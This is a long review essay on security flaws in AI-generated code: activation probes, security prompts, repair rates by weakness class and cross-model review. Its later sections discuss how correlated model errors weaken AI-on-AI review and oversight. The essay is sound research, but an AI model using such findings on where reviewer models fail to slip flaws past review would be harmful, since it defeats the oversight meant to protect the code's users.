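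These figures provide little evidence about missing checks, because a static analyser had to mark the vulnerable statement, and analysers often can't detect that something is absent. A second test avoids this problem by using 808 pairs of vulnerable and secure programs and counting a line as flawed if the secure version changes it. The method ranked such a line first in 77% of pairs, compared with 27% for a random order.

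Rahman and colleagues also compared the method with GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge on a smaller sample of 148 tasks.

| | Audit pressure | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a secure program | 77% | 68% |
| Ranked the vulnerable statement first | 54% | 70% |
| Insecure programs flagged, at a 12% false alarm rate | 32% | 21% |

The first difference could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. The judge was also at a disadvantage when both programs had flaws, because it identified vulnerable lines without scoring their severity. It was clearly better at finding the vulnerable line.

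The last row matters most for using audit pressure as an alarm. Audit pressure can often identify the safer of two programs for the same task, but when it is applied to programs one at a time, it misses two-thirds of the insecure ones at that false alarm rate.

### Looking inside the model

A model may also hold information about a flaw that its written answer doesn't reflect. As the model reads code, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from those numbers whether the code is vulnerable.

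Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, compared prompting with probing on several sizes of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. When prompted to identify vulnerable code, with a description of the weakness and four worked examples, most models did no better than guessing. Probes on the same models' activations separated vulnerable from secure code more accurately. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers trained each probe on roughly 50 to 150 labelled examples, but the probes could only have found the information if it was already in the activations.

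*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) trained probes on four weakness classes and tested them on 147 real Python vulnerabilities from other classes. Across five open models, the probes scored the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases. When the models wrote a verdict, they gave the same answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases. The models' probabilities for "yes" and "no" were more informative than their written answers. With step-by-step reasoning, these probabilities performed close to the probes, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

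*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger signal in C code. Using eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, it identified the riskier version in up to 88% of pairs. But when a probe had to judge a program on its own, its AUROC was only about 0.65. In SPLASH too, comparing two versions is much easier than deciding whether one program is safe. Melo and colleagues also warn that their measure may partly detect general differences between code before and after any edit, whether or not the edit concerned security.

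All three studies tested detection on finished code. Yu and colleagues also ran their probes while models were writing and adjusted the activations whenever a probe signalled a flaw, which raised the share of secure code from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 8.9%. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues also studied six open models as they generated code. They averaged the difference between activations for secure and insecure answers to get a direction that represents security. In one example, the activations for the tokens of an insecure password function pointed strongly in the opposite direction. The researchers conclude that models are often aware of flaws as they write them.

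"Aware" may be too strong, but the direction does affect the code. When Wendlinger and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards security, it wrote a database query with placeholders. When they pushed the other way, it put the user's text directly into the query, as in the customer search from the opening example. The model could write either version, depending on a small change to its activations.

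An equally small change to the prompt can do the same. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) replaced the comma after "otherwise" with a V in a request for a function that unpacks archives. DeepSeek-Coder had included a check that keeps files inside the chosen folder, but left it out after the change, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the omission.

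Sternfeld and colleagues also trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code. The probes predicted whether the code would be both working and secure with an average AUROC of 0.75 for input-handling flaws and 0.67 for flaws such as a weak algorithm or an unsafe setting. One interpretation is that the activations at this point partly determine whether a function will contain a check, while a setting is determined only when the model reaches that word. Because the probes had to predict function and security together, part of their performance may come from predicting whether the code would work.

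None of these studies probes a leading commercial model, because outsiders can't read those models' activations.

### What changes when the prompt asks for secure code

Wu and colleagues repeated their test with four models after adding one sentence to every task. The added sentence asked the agent to meet the functional requirements while making the code secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

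| Model | Working and secure: without → with reminder | Working but insecure: without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% → 46.2% | 64.4% → 41.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 21.3% → 38.2% | 65.8% → 49.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% → 37.6% | 67.3% → 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% → 19.1% | 55.6% → 51.3% |

For three of the models, the reminder greatly improved security with little loss of functionality, so they must have been able to write many of the missing protections all along. DeepSeek hardly improved, and even GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote working but insecure code for two tasks in five. Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that models lack secure-coding knowledge. For some vulnerability classes, a missing requirement explains the failures at least as well. For example, asking for security doesn't tell an agent which data are secret. With the reminder, the three models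 that improved reached about 50% on memory safety and path handling, but information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom.

Older models gained less from security instructions. When Blain and Noiseux added one to 50 prompts for five models, the average share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Memory-allocation flaws remained almost as common, although the instruction specifically mentioned integer overflow. Blain and Noiseux suggest that patterns learned from training data outweighed the instruction, which is possible, but they did not test it.

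Asking a model for more secure code can also break the program. In the *SoK* experiments, a security prompt raised the share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's programs on CWEval that were both working and secure from 60.5% to 72.3%. With a stronger method, in which the model criticised and revised its own code, 95.8% of the working programs were secure, but far fewer programs worked, so the share that were both fell to 57.1%. In one case, the model replaced the required encryption method with a more modern one, and the rest of the system could no longer decrypt the data.

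*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a similar result on a small set of BaxBench tasks. When the prompt listed security requirements, 86% of working solutions withstood the attacks, compared with 65% when it did not. The number of solutions that both worked and were secure was 18 out of 28 with the requirements and 17 without them.

A detailed list can have other side effects. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 400 web applications from 100 descriptions, with and without a paragraph of security requirements. With the paragraph, scanners reported about a third fewer problems for both agents. The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside libraries that the applications declared, partly because agents added login systems to applications that had no users. The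 added libraries led to more warnings about known library vulnerabilities, even as serious warnings about the agents' own code fell by nearly half.

Andročec's paragraph included an instruction to the agents to make sure that "users can act only on their own resources", the rule that the shop's invoice page breaks. But the scanners did not log in as one customer and request another's data, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents followed this rule.

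## Do the classes that models introduce coincide with those they miss?

The classes coincide only in part. Models often introduce path traversal and memory errors but seldom SQL injection, and good reviewers find most instances of all three. Missing authorization checks may be both common in generated code and hard to find, but the evidence comes from small samples.

No published study appears to report both how often current models introduce each class of flaw and how often the same models miss it in generated code. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, mentions as a risk, rather than a finding, that an agent might fail to report the patterns it tends to write.

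### Studies that come close

Blain and Noiseux measured both the flaws that models introduce and those they miss when reviewing their own code, but broke down only the introduced flaws by category. Seven models wrote programs for 100 prompts in each of five categories. COBALT, the researchers' tool, found flaws in 87% of the programs for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for input handling, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. The self-review test used a smaller set of programs, and its results are reported only by model.

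In the published counts, 68 of the 90 programs with a proven flaw were in C, where the typical flaw was an overflow in calculating how much memory to reserve. The models failed to flag 19 flawed programs in total. Even if all 19 were in C, the models flagged about 72% of the flawed C programs. These older models therefore seem to have recognised most of the mistakes they made most often. However, the test had no secure programs as controls, which limits what this lower bound can show.

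In *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026), a model searched for flaws in Python programs that static analysers had passed. It ran five times on each program and had to check every possible flaw against MITRE's definition of the weakness class. An exploit test of the flaws it reported can then expose some false positives. But the test doesn't cover flaws the model missed, so the design cannot produce a miss rate. Kahn and Hastings's review of nine scripts has the same problem, because the only list of flaws is the one Claude Code wrote.

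Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich have the best matched data, since the same agents wrote and reviewed the code. But the agents reviewed it only for memory errors. A review for the seven vulnerability classes in the team's web tasks would have come close to the missing study, which would compare the classes that models introduce with those they miss.

### Eight classes side by side

For most classes, the rates at which models introduce and detect flaws have to come from separate studies, usually with different models and different code. The detection rate for SQL injection comes from *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026), which submitted old vulnerabilities as pull requests with misleading descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 identified the danger in more than 80% of the SQL injections, but in only 30% and 20%, respectively, of the use-after-free errors, where a program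 uses memory it has already released. For cryptography, *CIPHER* (2026) tested code from seven models and found at least one flaw in 56% to 89% of the answers, depending on the model.

| Class | How often models write it | How often reviewers find it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 16.3% of tasks, 18 models (Veracode) | Over 80% in human code, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (Melo and colleagues) |
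| Cross-site scripting | 82% of tasks, 18 models (Veracode); 0% of working programs from GPT-5.6 Sol (de Moura and colleagues) | 50% with GPT-5.4 and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in human code (Li and colleagues) |
| Log injection and response splitting | Nearly all working programs from most of 32 models (de Moura and colleagues) | No figure |
| Path traversal | At least half of working programs from every newest model except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro (de Moura and colleagues) | 76% with GPT-5.4 and 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in human code (Li and colleagues) |
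| Integer overflow and memory errors | 87% and 67% of programs from seven older models (Blain and Noiseux) | 68–84% of overflows and 82–86% of memory errors in human code, best four models (Yang and colleagues); 64–76% of memory errors in the agents' own code (Sun and colleagues) |
| Weak cryptography | 12.6% of tasks (Veracode); 25% of programs (Blain and Noiseux); 56–89% of answers (*CIPHER*) | No figure |
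| Missing authorization | No direct figure; 18.3% of attempts at access-control tasks worked and were secure, six models (Wu and colleagues) | None or one of five pairs, depending on the model, in human code (Sun and Meng) |
| Logic errors | No figure | 62–70% in human code, best four models (Yang and colleagues) |

The cryptography figures vary too widely to say whether the class is common, and the tests differ in their tasks, models and scoring. *CIPHER* also worded each request in three ways, which made little difference. A flaw appeared in 77% of answers to the insecure version, 74% to the neutral version and 72% to the version asking for secure code.

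The evidence on memory errors is also less clear than it appears in the table. In the Bochum tests, the memory-safety tasks had the lowest share of insecure programs for every one of the 32 models. Some of the gap between this result and Blain and Noiseux's must come from the oracle. COBALT reports an unchecked multiplication wherever some number could make it overflow, whereas the Bochum researchers counted a program as insecure only if an attack succeeded. But the newest agents still wrote memory errors in about half of their programs when similar insecure code was nearby.

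Detection rates also depend on the instructions. The reviewers that did badly on use-after-free errors received a general review prompt that did not mention security. The test left out pull requests that two weaker models had both rejected, so it was harder than a random sample.

#### Sorting the classes

Here, a vulnerability class counts as common if typical models introduce it in at least half of the relevant programs, and as visible if the better reviewers find more than half of the flaws. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but moving them slightly would change little except how cross-site scripting and path traversal are classified.

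| | Reviewers find most | Reviewers miss most |
|---|---|---|
| **Models often write it** | Cross-site scripting, path traversal, integer overflow and memory errors | Possibly missing authorization |
| **Models seldom write it** | SQL injection | No known class |

Three of the eight classes can't yet be compared on introduction and detection rates. Log injection and response splitting are common, but nobody has published how often reviewers find them. Reviewers find most logic errors, but there is no introduction rate for them. Weak cryptography lacks a detection rate and has three incompatible introduction rates.

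Four classes have usable figures for both how often models introduce them and how often reviewers miss them. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection fit the idea that common flaws are harder to find, because models write cross-site scripting far more often than SQL injection and reviewers miss it more often. Path traversal and memory errors don't fit, because models often write them and reviewers miss few of them. With only four classes, and different reviewers for most of them, it is uncertain whether the covariance between introduction and miss rates is positive or negative.

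Models also differ in which vulnerability classes they introduce. In the Bochum tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol no longer introduces cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, while Qwen's newest model introduces them every time.

The most important missing measurement is how often reviewers detect log injection, the class with the highest introduction rate in the table. If they miss it as often as models write it, it could account for more escaped flaws than all the other classes combined, but its introduction rate hardly matters if they find nearly all of it. The experiment would be easy to run because almost any program that logs a user's message would provide a flaw to review, though it would also need programs that log safely as controls.

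### Do models leave out checks and then overlook the gap?

Models do not miss all the kinds of missing-check flaws that they write. The unchecked memory sizes in older models' programs and the overfilled buffers in current agents' programs are both missing-check flaws, and the models flagged most of those programs in review. The most persistent flaw in generated code, log injection, is a data-flow flaw rather than a missing-check flaw.

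The hypothesis is more plausible for authorization, because code like the shop's invoice page gives no hint of the rule that it breaks.

Sun and Meng found another possible reason for poor results on such flaws. When a model explained a vulnerability wrongly, it often gave "insufficient input validation" as the cause, whatever the real flaw was. This error would matter little for injection, where unchecked input is the problem. On the invoice page, it would lead the reviewer to check whether 1042 is a valid number, and that check would pass.

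Nearby code may also mislead models, both when they write code and when they review it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain a vulnerable choice, the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. In the tests at Airbnb, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri saw Sonnet 4.6 notice a security-relevant pattern, find a plausible safeguard nearby, such as an authorization rule on a neighbouring function, and stop without verifying that it covered the code in question. So if every page in the shop required a login and none checked ownership, an agent could copy the pattern and a reviewer could accept the login as sufficient. Nobody has tested whether the two failures occur on the same code.

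#### Evidence against a blind spot for authorization

The Airbnb results also include the best evidence that models can find missing authorization, which is not among the kinds of flaw that all three models consistently missed. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri sampled authorization flaws separately from other flaws because they were heavily over-represented among the company's confirmed vulnerabilities. The researchers suspect that the models and the prompt focus so much on authorization that the models miss flaws in business rules.

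The instructions for searching existing code required the model to confirm that every entry point had a working access-control check, and included examples of flaws common at the company. With them, Sonnet 4.6 found 71% of the flaws, compared with 32.5% under the more cautious instructions for pull requests. On the pull requests, it made about 25 tool calls per change on average, but in 74% of its misses it reported nothing.

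The two tests differ in other ways, and the paper does not report recall separately for authorization. Still, a fixed inability to detect missing checks would not easily explain the difference.

One of Sonnet's misses also shows how hard it is to measure recall by class. The known flaw exposed private messages through one part of a service. Sonnet reported eight problems, including flaws of the same class, missing authorization checks, in five related parts of the service. All eight may have been real, but the test counted this as a miss because none was the flaw on record.

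Estimates of how often models introduce authorization flaws are no more certain. Static analysers undercount missing guards, as Rahman and colleagues note, and Wu and colleagues count insecure programs together with broken ones. If 18.3% of attempts worked and were secure, the share with an access-control flaw could be anything up to 81.7%.

Missing authorization therefore remains the best candidate for a vulnerability class that models both introduce and miss, at least when the reviewer isn't specifically told to look for it. But the evidence comes from only five pairs of Python functions and a few other small samples.

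### Which flaws can models repair?

Repair results broken down by weakness class are easier to find. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, Rashidi (2026) wrote 21 short programs in Python, JavaScript, Go and Java, each with one well-known vulnerability, covering 12 weakness classes in total. Rashidi asked seven open models to fix the vulnerability in each program and return the corrected code. Some requests failed, which left 131 repairs to score.

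A repair counted as successful if the repaired code no longer matched a text pattern for the insecure code and did match a second pattern for its secure replacement. By this standard, 101 repairs (77%) succeeded, and the models' individual rates ranged from 52% to 90%.

| Flaw | Usual repair | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers | Use a cryptographic random source | 12 of 12 |
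| Any website may read the program's replies | List the permitted websites | 7 of 7 |
| SQL injection | Use placeholders | 27 of 28 |
| Password or key in the code | Load it from outside the code | 10 of 11 |
| Server-side request forgery | Check the address | 4 of 5 |
| Operating-system command injection | Avoid the command shell | 10 of 13 |
| Cross-site scripting | Escape the text | 5 of 7 |
| Disabled signature check | Turn the check on | 5 of 7 |
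| Weak password hash | Use a strong password hash | 13 of 21 |
| Unsafe loading of data | Use a safe loader | 2 of 4 |
| Path traversal | Check the path | 6 of 13 |
| Open redirect | Check the destination | 0 of 3 |

Rashidi concludes that models reliably repair flaws that have one standard library fix, such as placeholders for SQL injection. They do worst on flaws that require adding a check, such as open redirects or path traversal. Rashidi suggests that models both introduce these flaws and struggle to repair them because they have to come up with the check, whereas a library call is a straightforward substitution.

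The totals support this. Repairs succeeded in 52 of 61 cases (85%) for SQL injection, random numbers and password hashes, which Rashidi gives as examples of flaws with standard fixes. They succeeded in 10 of 21 cases (48%) for open redirects, path traversal and server-side request forgery, which need a new check.

The divide between flaws with a standard fix and flaws that need a check is less clear in individual classes. Password hashing has a standard fix, but the models succeeded in only 13 of 21 attempts. Server-side request forgery needs a check, and four of five repairs succeeded. Rashidi also writes that the ranking of easy and hard classes holds in all four languages, but the only Go program had a SQL injection, so Go has no ranking.

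#### Partial repairs

In 16% of all repairs, the model removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one. These partial repairs make up about 21 of the 30 failures. Rashidi gives the example of a model that deletes the weak hash and then stores the password as plain text. A scanner that looks for the weak hash would pass the new code, even though it is less secure than the original.

Some of the repairs counted as partial may be good ones. A text pattern can easily find a standard library call by its name, but a programmer can check a file path or a redirect in many ways, and a pattern will match only some of them. This would lower the scores of the classes that did worst. Patterns could also make scores too high, because they can match a check that an attacker could get around.

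The password results suggest that missing knowledge was not the only cause of the failed repairs. Rashidi also had nine open models write new programs for 31 tasks, and every program for storing passwords used a strong hash. But models from the same group often failed to produce one when they repaired a program that used MD5, an old and fast hash. They may have kept too much of the original code, or the pattern used to check the repairs may have missed valid ones.

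#### Comparing writing with repair

Rashidi's two experiments also allow a rough comparison between the flaws models write and the flaws they can fix. Path traversal fits the hypothesis that the flaws models find hard to avoid are also hard for them to repair. When the task was to serve a file by name from a folder, 42% of the generated programs matched the pattern for path traversal, and fewer than half of the repairs for that class succeeded. SQL injection also fits, since the models introduced no cases of it in the code they wrote and successfully repaired nearly all the cases in the repair experiment.

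Hard-coded secrets are an exception. The models put a secret key or password directly into up to half of their programs, depending on the task, but removed it in 10 of 11 repair attempts. They wrote one whenever a complete program seemed to need a value there, often as a placeholder for the developer to replace.

#### Why repair says little about detection

As in the repair test by Gong and colleagues, the prompt stated that the program was vulnerable, so Rashidi's models could not raise a false alarm.

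A model can also repair a flaw without detecting it. If asked to correct the customer search, it may write a new query with placeholders because it always writes queries that way. Conversely, a model may detect an unsafe redirect but write a check that doesn't work.

Repairing code partly means generating new code, so the flaws that models fail to repair should partly match those they write, even if the same models are excellent at finding them. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), every model introduced new cross-site scripting at least once when refining insecure programs. The paper also warns that models may introduce log injection, because they tend to add log messages when they tidy up code. Both flaws are among the classes that models most often introduce when writing code from scratch.

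### From human code to generated code

Most detection figures in the class table come from human-written code. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that there is "every reason to expect" models to find flaws in generated code as well, because evidence is growing that they can find flaws in human-written code. The essay's main argument, however, is that checking generated code with more AI will leave rare but serious flaws undiscovered.

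It is reasonable to expect skill at finding vulnerabilities in human code to carry over to model-written code. An unescaped string in a database query is dangerous whoever wrote it, and models learned many of their insecure patterns from human code. The best direct evidence is that current agents found most of the memory errors in their own programs. Their recall was lower than on the human code in SecPRBench, but the tests differed too much to tell whether authorship contributed to the difference.

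Farhad and Dass are more doubtful, writing that detectors trained on human code may not work on generated code because its vulnerabilities have a different structure. They cite the PrimeVul dataset for this, but by their own account it contains only human code, so it can't support the comparison. Elsewhere they treat this as an open question that LLMVul, their collection of generated functions, could help answer. The detectors they name are specialised systems such as LineVul, and if those failed on generated code, a general model like GPT-6 Sol would not necessarily fail too.

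Generated code does look different. Rashidi's classifier used simple features, such as length and the number of imports, to distinguish model-written programs from Stack Overflow answers with 93% accuracy, compared with 78% for always guessing "model". On average, the generated programs were about three times as long and had three times the proportion of comments. They handled errors in 31% of cases, compared with 8% for the Stack Overflow answers. Those answers are often fragments, so the contrast with a company's production code would be smaller. But if reviewers are less strict with neat, well-documented code, as some of the experiments on self-preference suggest, even ordinary flaws could be harder to spot in generated code.

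A reviewer's overall recall could also change simply because the mix of flaws is different. In SecPRBench, Claude Opus 5.5 found 85.6% of memory-safety flaws and 61.6% of logic errors, and its overall recall was 74%. If it had the same recall within each class on a set of generated programs with 20 memory-safety flaws and 80 logic errors, it would find about 66 of the 100 flaws, and a company relying on the 74% figure would be too optimistic.

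Direct tests are rare partly because benchmark designers avoid generated code. Melo and colleagues chose historical vulnerabilities to exclude the peculiarities of model-written code, which makes sense for their purpose but doesn't test whether results transfer to such code. LLMVul does contain generated code, but it has almost nothing on invoices, and buffer handling accounts for 85% of the findings that one of its main scanners could classify. Once someone has confirmed that the errors are real, it could help show whether reviewers find buffer errors as easily in generated C as in human-written C.

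## Does another model catch what the first one missed?

A second model usually catches some of what the first one missed, though less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one review by the model that wrote the material and one by another developer's model together found 57% of planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by the first model. Two reviews by the other developer's model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

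### A second look, a stronger reviewer or a different one

Suppose one model reviews the shop's invoice page and reports nothing, and a model from another company then finds the missing ownership check. The two models may tend to miss different flaws. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so the first model might have found this flaw on a second try. Or the second model may be better at security review, in which case the shop could use it alone. Using both models is worthwhile only if they find more together than the better one would find with the same number of reviews.

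An experiment on ordinary programming shows how easy it is to confuse these gains. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then review both sets. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. A program counted as working if it passed hidden tests.

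| Writer | Reviewer | Working before review | Working after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

Claude's review added 21 working programs to GPT-5.5's total, which looks like a strong case for cross-model review. But GPT-5.5 gained 15 just by reviewing its own work, so a second look could account for most of the improvement. The other six could come from Claude being stronger, from its being different, or from chance. (At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the answer.)

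When GPT-5.5, the weaker model, reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three of Claude's ten failures, as many as Claude fixed itself, but broke 13 programs that had worked. No combination with a reviewer beat Claude working alone. These were contest problems with fully stated requirements, so the results are weak evidence about security review, but they show that a different model can make things worse if it is allowed to rewrite the code.

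SecPRBench gives a comparable example for security. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol raised the number of flaws found from 148 to 202. Using both models would have found only 206, so keeping the older one as a second reviewer adds very little.

### Thirty artifacts and 150 planted errors

Song's experiment from October 2026 comes closer to separating the gains. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean (ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts). It planted five errors in each, one of each type: a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, a failure to allow for real operating conditions, a missing way to recover from problems, and a missing feature.

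There were ten review conditions. Four used Claude:

- in the conversation where it had written the artifact
- in that conversation again, as a second pass
- as a sub-agent that saw the original request
- in a fresh session that saw only the artifact

The other six conditions used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. Every condition had three sessions per artifact, for 900 sessions in all.

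Song scored single reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 32.3%, but not significantly higher than Claude in a fresh session, at 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, so coming from a different company did not make up for being a weaker model. The second pass in the same conversation scored lowest, at 21.7%, and was the only condition that differed significantly from a fresh Claude session.

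The more interesting results come from pairs of reviews. These reviewers all saw only the artifact.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude once | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 once | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two Claude reviews (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22). But a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews, so GPT-5.4 seems to have been the stronger reviewer on this material, and two GPT-5.4 reviews are a fairer comparison. On the 29 artifacts where no session had failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. That difference of about four percentage points could easily be due to chance, since the interval runs from −2.1 to 10.3.

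A third reviewer hardly helped. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair raised the total from 85 errors to 87.

#### Measuring the overlap

Song uses *Jaccard overlap* to measure how often two reviewers find the same errors. It is the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. If reviewer A finds errors 1, 2, 3 and 4, and reviewer B finds errors 3, 4 and 5, they share two of the five errors, an overlap of 40%. For Claude and GPT-5.4, the overlap was 35 of 85 errors, or 41%.

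Across all runs, the findings of two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52% on average, those of two GPT-5.4 sessions by 59%, and those of a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session by 46%. This is consistent with different models detecting somewhat different problems.

Overlap can also be low because one model finds few flaws. If B had found only flaw 4, the overlap would fall to 25%, although B would add nothing to A's list. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest reviewer, which may be why it and Claude had the lowest average overlap of the pairs Song reports, 37%.

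Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They shared 35 of these, so together they found 85. If their finds had been unrelated, they would have shared about 24 and found about 96 together. The two models' finds therefore overlapped more than those of two independent reviewers would, but less than those of two runs of the same model.

#### How far to trust the result

Song is the only author and also produced the earlier reports from which the artifacts and the Claude reviews come. The records of those reviews are a serious weakness because none include the model's raw output, so nobody can verify the Claude half of the main comparison. Song's audit also found that in one run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not be unedited model output. Song excluded that run, along with 14 failed sessions.

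The three fresh Claude runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the table uses the best one. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and the Claude pairs found 30% to 43%, so the worst mixed pair did slightly better than the best Claude pair.

A program decided which findings matched a planted error. A finding on the right line could earn credit even if it described a different problem. The program also compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, while 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English. If Claude got fewer matches because of this, the results would exaggerate the advantage of the mixed pair.

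Only a third of the artifacts are code. On those, Claude in a fresh session did better than GPT-5.4, with an F1 of 41% compared with 37%, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 led by 42% to 25%. The errors were also general defects, not specifically security flaws. Claude planted them deliberately, so the experiment can't show whether it overlooks the mistakes it makes by accident.

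Song also ran the comparison on published outputs from older models that had checked 900 model responses for mistakes. The mixed pair found only half a percentage point more than two reviews by the same model, well within the margin of error.

### Twenty-three flaws that eight models missed

SecPRBench offers a larger test of whether models miss the same things, this time with real vulnerabilities. If the eight models' misses were independent, the expected number of flaws that all of them missed would be the product of their miss rates, multiplied by the 265 flaws:

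```
265 × 0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 ≈ 0.05
```

The actual number was 23, more than 400 times as many.

Smaller groups of models also tend to miss the same flaws. Yang and colleagues report that Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 together found 238 flaws and missed 27, whereas they would have missed only three or four if their misses were independent. The other five models added only four more finds. The three models still found 31 more flaws than Grok did alone, but Grok might have found some of those on a second or third attempt. Each model reviewed each change only once, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from using different models.

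As Eckhardt and Lee's result implies, differences in difficulty alone could explain why all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. The overlap is therefore not proof that the models share blind spots from their training. Suppose each model independently had only a 5% chance of finding each of the 35 hardest flaws among the 265. The chance that all eight would miss a given one is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so they would all miss about 23 of the 35. The other 230 flaws could be easy enough to keep the models' overall miss rates at their actual levels.

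Yang and colleagues list four possible explanations that their data cannot separate: difficult flaws, grading criteria that are hard to meet, mistakes by the model that graded the reports, and shared training data. Difficulty may matter, since human developers merged all 265 changes and so presumably overlooked the flaws too. And Claude Opus 5.5 found six of the 23 when it ran in Anthropic's more thorough security harness, so a model with the usual training can find at least those six.

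Difficulty and training are also hard to separate in principle. A flaw may be difficult for every model because the public code they learned from rarely contains the check that would prevent it. Whatever the cause, a company choosing reviewers would be far too confident if it multiplied their miss rates to estimate the chance that all of them miss a flaw.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

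Outside code review, researchers have compared far more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public collections to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Agreement when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
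| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that holds for code review, the strongest models might be the least useful for checking each other.

These figures don't prove shared training either. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models could agree more often than random guessing would predict even if their training had nothing in common. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to agree on wrong answers when they were actually right. The measure leaves out whether two models fail on the same questions, which matters for review.

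Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes accuracy into account. Its simplest version is

```
similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)
             / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Zero means independence and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

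The simple formula also works for Song's main pair, Claude and GPT-5.4. Of the 150 errors, both models found the same 35 and missed the same 65, so they agreed on 67%, compared with 52% expected by chance. That gives a similarity of about 0.31.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on the multiple-choice version. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen without favouritism, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as right. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models' mistakes were more alike. Both studies mostly test knowledge,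 using models from 2024 or earlier.

#### Follow-ups on code

Results from 2026 suggest that programming is similar. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each request building on the code from the previous ones. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by every model and another 16% by none. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of chains of either kind would have been less than one. Stronger models completed the same requests as weaker ones, plus some more. This fits the finding in SPLASH that whether a program was insecure depended much more on the task than on the model.

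Extra models can be useful even when their failures are correlated. Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents and found that combining three programs by majority vote still improved reliability on average.

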